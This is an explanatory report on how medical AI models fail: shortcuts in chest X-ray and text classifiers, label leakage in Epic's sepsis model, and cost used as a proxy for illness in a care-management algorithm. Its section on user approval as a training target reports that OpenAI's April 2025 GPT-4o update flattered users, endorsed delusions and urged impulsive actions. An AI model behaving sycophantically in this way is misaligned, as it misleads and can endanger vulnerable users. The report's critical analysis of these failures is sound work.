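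In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the data in a new setting. The measurements support a weaker claim, because the percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 is a loose tendency with many exceptions, so the best model on average need not be the worst on those subsets.

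It also matters that the software chose the subsets. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 images right and model B gets 80, including 8 of the 10 that A gets wrong. Then only A gets the other 18 right. If the software removes 11 of those 18, B gets 80 of the remaining 89 images right and A gets 79. With only two models, then, a large subset that reverses the ranking is almost no evidence of shortcuts.

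To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that had played no part in the search. The reversal remained, though it was weaker when those models also had a different type of design. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets found by the search are not just hard or mislabelled images. This is good evidence that many models share a weakness on the same images, which a shared shortcut would explain.

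The evidence does not show what the shortcut is or which of a hospital's patients are at risk. The search used the correct answer for every image, which a hospital does not have for a new patient. The selected X-rays were also much like the rest in their recorded details. For example, one category of disease of the lung's lining appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% of the full set. Because the overall correlation was still 0.86, a buyer who knows nothing else should prefer the model with the higher accuracy, but should not assume that it is better for every group.

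### Looking for the clue before release

External validation is the most direct check, and it exposed the pneumonia and COVID-19 models described earlier. It needs labelled cases from another site, and it misses a shortcut if the same clue is present there. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a test on their X-rays might well have produced another high average score. A lower score at a new site may also have causes other than a shortcut, such as differences in the patients or the labels. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question whether such tests reveal shortcuts by comparing their results with known faults in question-answering models.

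A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular clue can remove it from the input, or add it, and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the markers on X-rays. But the developer has to know which clue to suspect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this step for models that classify text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible clues as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "never". Software keeps the clues that are associated with a particular label in two separate portions of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the clue while preserving the right answer, and a third checks the rewrites. *UNMASK* counts a clue as one the classifier uses if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than a set amount.

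One test of UNMASK used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten clues that the search found in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when it was present. A developer who looked only for correlations in the data would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut the models used. In a second task, with reviews labelled as positive or negative, edits to the text showed that BERT depended on none of the 13 words or phrases tested. This was expected, because the task is about words that express approval or dislike.

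UNMASK can find only clues that someone could write as a simple rule about the text, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. Its edits can also change more than the clue. In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 still had the right answer. The software often removed several clues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each clue.

Developers often check image models with heat maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. A heat map can reveal that a model recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. But the viewer must know which parts of the picture should matter, and the method works badly when the shortcut is in the same place as the real evidence. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray, so a heat map centred on the lungs would not have shown that their model relied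 on signs of disease.

A heat map also explains only one decision. A method called SpRAy groups the heat maps of many images so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of pictures. Delzer and Bender tested it under conditions common in medicine, with little data and a clue that almost always matched the label. It struggled when the features were complex or when exceptions to that match were very rare. These limits affect repair as well as detection, because four of the five correction methods they compared require the images containing the clue to be marked, and they used SpRAy to avoid marking them by hand. The fifth method, which adds altered versions of the training images, was the most consistently effective.

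They also found that choosing between repaired models was unreliable because exceptions were rare. If a developer has 200 validation images and the clue matches the label in 98% of them, the developer can use only the other four to check whether a repair has worked. Getting one more of those four right raises the score on exceptions by 25 percentage points.

Bolaños and colleagues automated part of the search for shortcuts with software that silences parts of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier, then uses language models to describe them. The software identified three of the classifiers' four shortcuts, including laughter used as a sign of applause. For the fourth, wind used as a sign of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". It also reported "explosion" for a classifier that relied on applause. A person still has to listen to the clips and decide which sounds are legitimate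 evidence.

### Clearance without evidence on patients' outcomes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

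| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication from a trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcome, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect result, and only nine reported results by subgroup. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

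These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's public summaries, some of which they could not open, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A device with no registered trial may still have gone through other testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of these devices reported an analysis of past cases and 8.6% a formal clinical trial. The remaining 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier device.

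Clearing devices without outcome trials can be reasonable. These trials are slow and expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the software may be out of date by the time one ends. If doctors already know how to treat a disease, good evidence that a device detects it may be enough, and patients go without a useful device while it waits for approval. The FDA also receives reports from manufacturers after release and keeps some of its monitoring private, so a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight is missing. The review did not compare AI with other medical devices, many of which also reach the market with limited evidence.

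An outcome trial would not necessarily expose a shortcut, either. If it recruited patients at the hospitals that supplied the training data, the misleading clue would be present in the trial too, and an average benefit could still hide harm to a subgroup. The case against demanding a large trial for every version of every device is therefore fairly strong. Tests at independent hospitals, with results reported by subgroup, would cost far less and address the problem more directly. Buyers often cannot tell whether a device has been tested this way. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023 and found that only 127 reported where their studies took place.

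## The Epic sepsis model and inputs that record what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each hour of delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%. But sepsis is hard to recognise early on, so hospitals want software that warns them before a doctor would notice it.

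Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Every 15 or 20 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8. Its 50 inputs include laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders (according to *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, in Healthcare IT News), and the medication orders included antibiotics.

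### How an antibiotic order gives the answer away

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood during sepsis. The order goes into the patient's record, which raises the model's next score. The patient often meets the formal criteria for sepsis only later. In a test on old records, the high score followed by sepsis looks like a successful early warning, even though the doctor had already acted.

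Researchers call this label leakage. An input reveals the answer, but only after a prediction would have been useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics early for 40 of them and for 95 of the other patients. A rule that flags everyone with an antibiotic order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. But it flags patients only after a doctor has acted, and it misses all ten patients whose sepsis the doctors overlooked. As with chest drains, external validation might well fail to detect this, because the same clue is present at other hospitals.

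The absence of a test can be just as revealing. In the emergency department data that Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) used in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. Knowing only whether someone had ordered the test, and not its result, would give an AUROC of about 0.75. (About half of these patients had sepsis, so the figure may not hold in an ordinary emergency department.)

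Prasad and colleagues point out that such a model could make care worse. If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no tests, a model that treats missing results as normal gives a low score. The score reassures the doctor, who delays testing further. They present this as a theoretical risk and do not document a case of it. Their alternative model used only age, sex and measurements that nurses take from nearly every patient on arrival. It had an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients, and a version that added three yes-or-no questions and the patient's history of major illness had an AUROC of 0.83.

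Other medical models have a cruder form of the same fault. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict events during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that the hospital finalises only after discharge. A model that predicts death might, for example, use the code for brain death as an input. That code would not exist yet in live use, so the developers would probably notice the problem. Antibiotic orders do appear in live records, so a model that relies on them keeps producing plausible scores.

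Doctors' actions also helped define the outcome that Epic's model learned to predict. According to *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a case counted as sepsis if the patient had the diagnosis and staff had placed a sepsis-specific order or completed a particular chart entry. Epic set the target six hours before that point, presumably to make the model predict sepsis in advance, but a doctor may already have ordered antibiotics by then.

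### The 2021 test in Michigan

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a University of Michigan committee overseeing machine learning, found that no one had independently checked the model his hospital was using. He and his colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalizations there from 2018 and 2019, counting only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, the University of Michigan reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

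At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The figures in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* are more useful for measuring how much the model added to the doctors' own judgment, which the figures above don't show. Of the patients the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time, and about 680 did not. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. So it caught about one in five of the patients an alert could have helped most, and staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one.

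Epic disputed the conclusions in a statement to TechTarget, saying that doctors might otherwise have missed those same 183 patients. It also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because six was within Epic's suggested range and the choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC. Tuning might have helped, but version 1's weights were fixed, so a hospital could probably adjust little besides the threshold.

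The disagreement over what counts as sepsis is more serious. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

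The model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the later version 2 on the same 198,494 hospital encounters under three common definitions and found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. This spread of 0.09 is smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but a difference in definitions could explain a good part of that gap.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65 from three studies of version 1, with 922,754 cases in all. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases at two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's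 ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

### Scoring the model before doctors act

The 2021 study showed that version 1 performed badly, but not why. To find out why, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

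| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, so they cannot explain the fall. The cut-off determines how much of the doctors' response is in the data. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. An ordinary evaluation includes scores up to the time the patient meets the criteria, so many of the scores that count in the model's favour came after a doctor had become suspicious. With those scores removed, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert carried almost no information.

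The first row also suggests how Epic could have obtained its higher figures without a calculation error. If Epic's evaluation dated sepsis later in the stay than Michigan's did, it would have counted more of these late scores.

However, a model has less data to use early in a hospital stay, which could lower its AUROC even if its inputs included no doctors' orders. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Epic's drop of 0.15 was 0.06 larger than the comparison model's. That difference is a better guide than the whole drop to how much Epic's model depended on orders, but it is still rough because the two models differed in other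 ways.

Version 1 could not pick out sepsis patients before their doctors did, and for a hospital that wants early warnings, that matters more than the cause. The cause matters more to a developer, because deleting the order inputs would remove the leak but might not produce a useful early warning. The comparison model had no such inputs and was still barely better than guessing at that stage. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the inputs encode clinicians' suspicions.

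### Version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Version 2 combines many decision trees instead of using one set of weights. Its inputs still include medications given and procedures performed, so information about what doctors already suspect could still be leaking into the model.

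The largest test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The middle column below excludes scores produced after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

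| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' recognition | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Version 2's performance therefore dropped very little in the comparison that had revealed version 1's weakness. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Among the cases version 2 caught, its median lead over clinicians was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

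This is good evidence of improvement, but the test was easier than real use would be. The Sepsis-3 criteria, as applied here, require a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis went untreated, who most need a warning, don't count as cases. The researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the model unreliable for them. This second group made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

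Version 2 was already sending alerts during the study, so an alert might have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then led to the patient being counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which counts against a large effect of this kind.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing anyone its scores. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores produced after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first lactate order. Version 2 may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, or it may have too little information that early.

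Easy cases also raised the overall AUROC. About two-thirds of the encounters in that study were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

False alarms remain common. At the four health systems, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* how much the measured rate of false alerts depends on the method of counting. They tested version 2 at three hospitals without training it on local patients. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Assessing the scores hour by hour, as a doctor would see them, gave an AUROC of 0.62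 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think this is because patients who develop sepsis often set off a premature alert, which silences the later, correct one. A hospital that mutes alerts would need to test the muted system, since the model's performance without muting does not reflect this loss.

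In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

### Effects on patients

The evaluations of version 1 measured missed cases and false alarms. They can't be used to estimate how many deaths, if any, the model caused. About 680 patients in the 2021 study had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics, but their doctors might have been just as late without the software. To show that the model harmed them, researchers would need evidence that low scores had reassured staff, or that frequent false alarms had led staff to ignore true ones. The Michigan researchers inferred a risk of such alert fatigue from the number of alerts, but did not observe how staff responded.

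The best evidence of benefit also concerns version 1. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial in its emergency department from August to December 2019. The last digit of a patient's internal ID number determined whether staff could see the alert. The model triggered an alert for 598 patients. Staff could see the alert for 285 of them, and it also went to a pharmacist. It was hidden for the other 313.

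| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) | 0.086 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alerts had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the trial showed faster treatment and more days at home, but the difference in deaths could be due to chance. About the same share of patients received antibiotics in both groups, so the alerts do not seem to have caused extra prescribing.

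A model that mostly followed doctors' suspicions could still help patients, partly because it did not always follow them. When Tarabichi, who led the trial, and his colleagues ran the model silently beforehand, the alert came before the antibiotics in 53.6% of cases. The pharmacist may also have helped by getting drugs to patients sooner, even when the alert added nothing to the doctor's knowledge. Once a doctor had ordered antibiotics, patients with a visible alert received them after a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours for the others.

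The trial could not separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's, and staff knew which patients had alerts. It also included only patients whom the model had flagged, so it could not detect harm to those it missed. In *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi told Contagion that the Michigan study tested how well the model performs, while his tested whether a physician performs better with it. That is a fair defence of the trial, but whether the model helps physicians may depend on the hospital. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes an analysis of past emergency cases in which the model made no difference to how quickly patients received antibiotics.

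A newer study reports a much larger benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared 86,884 hospital encounters from the 14 months before one health system switched on the Epic model's alerts with 14,254 from the four months after. The researchers used the earlier encounters to predict what percentage of the later patients would have died without the alerts. They expected 1.82% to die, and 1.21% did.

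The later period had no comparison group without alerts, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the drop in deaths. That period ran from late August to late December and left out the second half of winter, while the earlier one included a full winter. Sepsis was also less common after the launch, so the patients may have been healthier to begin with. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Deaths from all causes were a third lower than expected, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those.

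## Training a model on the wrong target

Epic's sepsis label depended partly on what staff had ordered or written in the chart. Developers often settle for a proxy label like this because no database records what they want to predict. For example, a hospital has billing records but no record of how much care each patient needs. A model can predict a proxy label accurately for everyone, without using a shortcut, and still harm people.

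The harm depends on how the label goes wrong. Let $Y$ be the true quantity and $\tilde Y$ the recorded label for a person in group $G$:

$$\tilde Y = Y + b_G + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero, and $b_G$ is an error that everyone in a group shares but that differs between groups.

Suppose each chronic illness requires $2,000 of care a year. Patients in group A get all the care they need. Patients in group B have more trouble reaching a doctor and get $2,000 less care than they need, so $b_A$ is zero and $b_B$ is −$2,000. A group B patient with four illnesses then costs $6,000, the same as a group A patient with three. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives these two patients the same score.

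More data won't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of cost more precise. Group B patients with four illnesses need $8,000 of care but cost $6,000 on average. If individual costs have a standard deviation of $10,000, the average cost of 100 such patients typically differs from $6,000 by about $1,000, and the average cost of 10,000 by about $100.

More data can make the problem worse. With few records, a model may miss the difference between the groups and predict cost from illness alone, which happens to be fairer than what it learns from more records, that group B costs less. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found in simulations and on real data that collecting more labels can increase bias if nobody accounts for the labels' errors. They also point out that data alone cannot reveal this kind of bias, because someone first has to decide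 what the label was supposed to measure.

When a model is trained to predict arrests instead of crime, giving it more inputs can also make it worse at ranking people by the crimes they will commit. Suppose police make an arrest for half of the offences in a heavily policed area and a fifth of those elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, were each arrested twice last year, so the first committed about four offences and the second about ten. If the average is six, and people tend to move halfway back to the average the next year, the first will commit five offences and the second eight. But the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second only 1.6. A model given the area will therefore rank the first person as the higher risk, even though the second will commit more offences. A model given only the number of past arrests will score them equally.

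In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove a general version of this for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. Leaving out an input makes the model more accurate about the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the input rises with the label but falls as the true outcome rises, or the reverse. It is hard to establish whether real crime data meet this condition, because nobody records all offences.

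Including each person's group in the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, using age, body mass index and race. Its risk scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when compared with diagnoses and blood tests combined.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

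Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who most need one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model of this kind. A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies its developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

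The researchers had the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs and medical records. The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

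The model predicted cost almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

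The model could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, so being uninsured does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute, but they could not separate these causes with their data.

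To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody can know in advance. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and these are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

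| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

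After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues describe putting the improvements into the product only as a goal.

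Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusions misleading. It told Healthcare Finance News that cost was only one of many elements in choosing patients and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. But in the health system studied, doctors' knowledge corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

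New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth after the study came out. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

The study showed that the model ranked Black patients level with healthier white patients. It did not measure how many patients became sicker or died because they missed a place in these programmes. Health systems widely regard the programmes as effective, so missing a place probably harmed patients, but the extent of that harm is unknown.

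Later work suggests that the problem was not confined to one product. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report finding the same pattern with other health organisations, and list other labels that carry a high risk of it. One example is missed appointments, which clinics predict so that they can schedule around them. The label counts everyone who failed to appear, including people who could not get transport. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) collects documented cases from courts, hiring and medicine.

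Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the 2019 researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A hospital that has no label except cost can still reduce the harm by choosing its inputs carefully.

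The study also led some organisations to check their algorithms. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that health systems came to a new centre there to have theirs checked. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm that sells risk models, applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and found no sign of it. Milliman had an interest in that result, but any vendor could run the same test.

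### User approval as a training target

People's approval of a chatbot's answers is also a proxy label. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly with several reward signals that rate its answers. In an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

People usually approve of helpful answers, but they also like being agreed with. In the equation, this adds an error to the label that probably differs between users. The error may be close to zero for someone who wants a recipe and large for someone who wants a delusion confirmed. Even a reward model free of shortcuts would therefore have favoured some flattery.

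OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the use of fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The company called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

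Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, generally found no problem. Its safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users trying the new version with that of other users. Employees told The New York Times that people preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reprinted in Khaleej Times).

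But the A/B test measured ratings, preferences and use, so it had the same flaw as the training signal. A user whose false belief the chatbot had just endorsed might well press thumbs-up and return the next day, which would count as a success in the test. Similarly, checking the hospital model against cost would have revealed no problem.

Some people inside the company noticed a problem. OpenAI says that expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that it released the update because of positive signals from users. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic, and management released it to prioritise engagement. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was and on management's motive, but in both, the company put users' reactions ahead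 of its staff's judgment. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes it endorsing harmful and delusional statements. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

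OpenAI's account does not state how many people were harmed, estimate how many conversations were affected, or compare how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. According to the account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so restoring the earlier version may have removed only part of the problem.

By 2026, claims that ChatGPT had caused harm had reached the courts. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit against OpenAI by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a jury will consider chatbot sycophancy in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, and private plaintiffs filed five more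 complaints, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These are all allegations, and even if courts uphold them, suits about ChatGPT in general will not show how much harm the April version added in the few days it was in use.

### Choosing a better target

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend starting from the decision the model will inform. The developer writes down what an ideal model would predict for that decision and compares it with the label actually used. The developer then groups people by the model's score and checks whether those with the same score have the same need, whatever their race or income. If they don't, the developer retrains the model on a label closer to the ideal.

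One objection is that every available label is imperfect, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge that the count of chronic conditions, like cost, depends on access to care, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. In the hospital study, though, missed diagnoses probably made the gap look smaller than it was, because patients who have trouble reaching a doctor are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses.

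Some imperfect labels do much more harm than others. An error that is the same for every patient leaves their ranking unchanged even if it is large, while a smaller error that lowers the label for one group moves that group down the list. Developers can check a model against several labels whose errors have different causes. For example, blood pressure and laboratory results don't depend on billing, and they too showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested software for comparing candidate labels on the hospital data, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. Someone still has to supply a better label for such software to choose.

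Collecting the true outcome for a small sample is often affordable even when collecting it for everyone is not. One of the health organisations that worked with Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues planned to send home blood-sugar tests to people whom a model considered likely to have uncontrolled diabetes but whom no doctor had tested. (Labels that exist only for people someone chose to test cause further problems of their own.)

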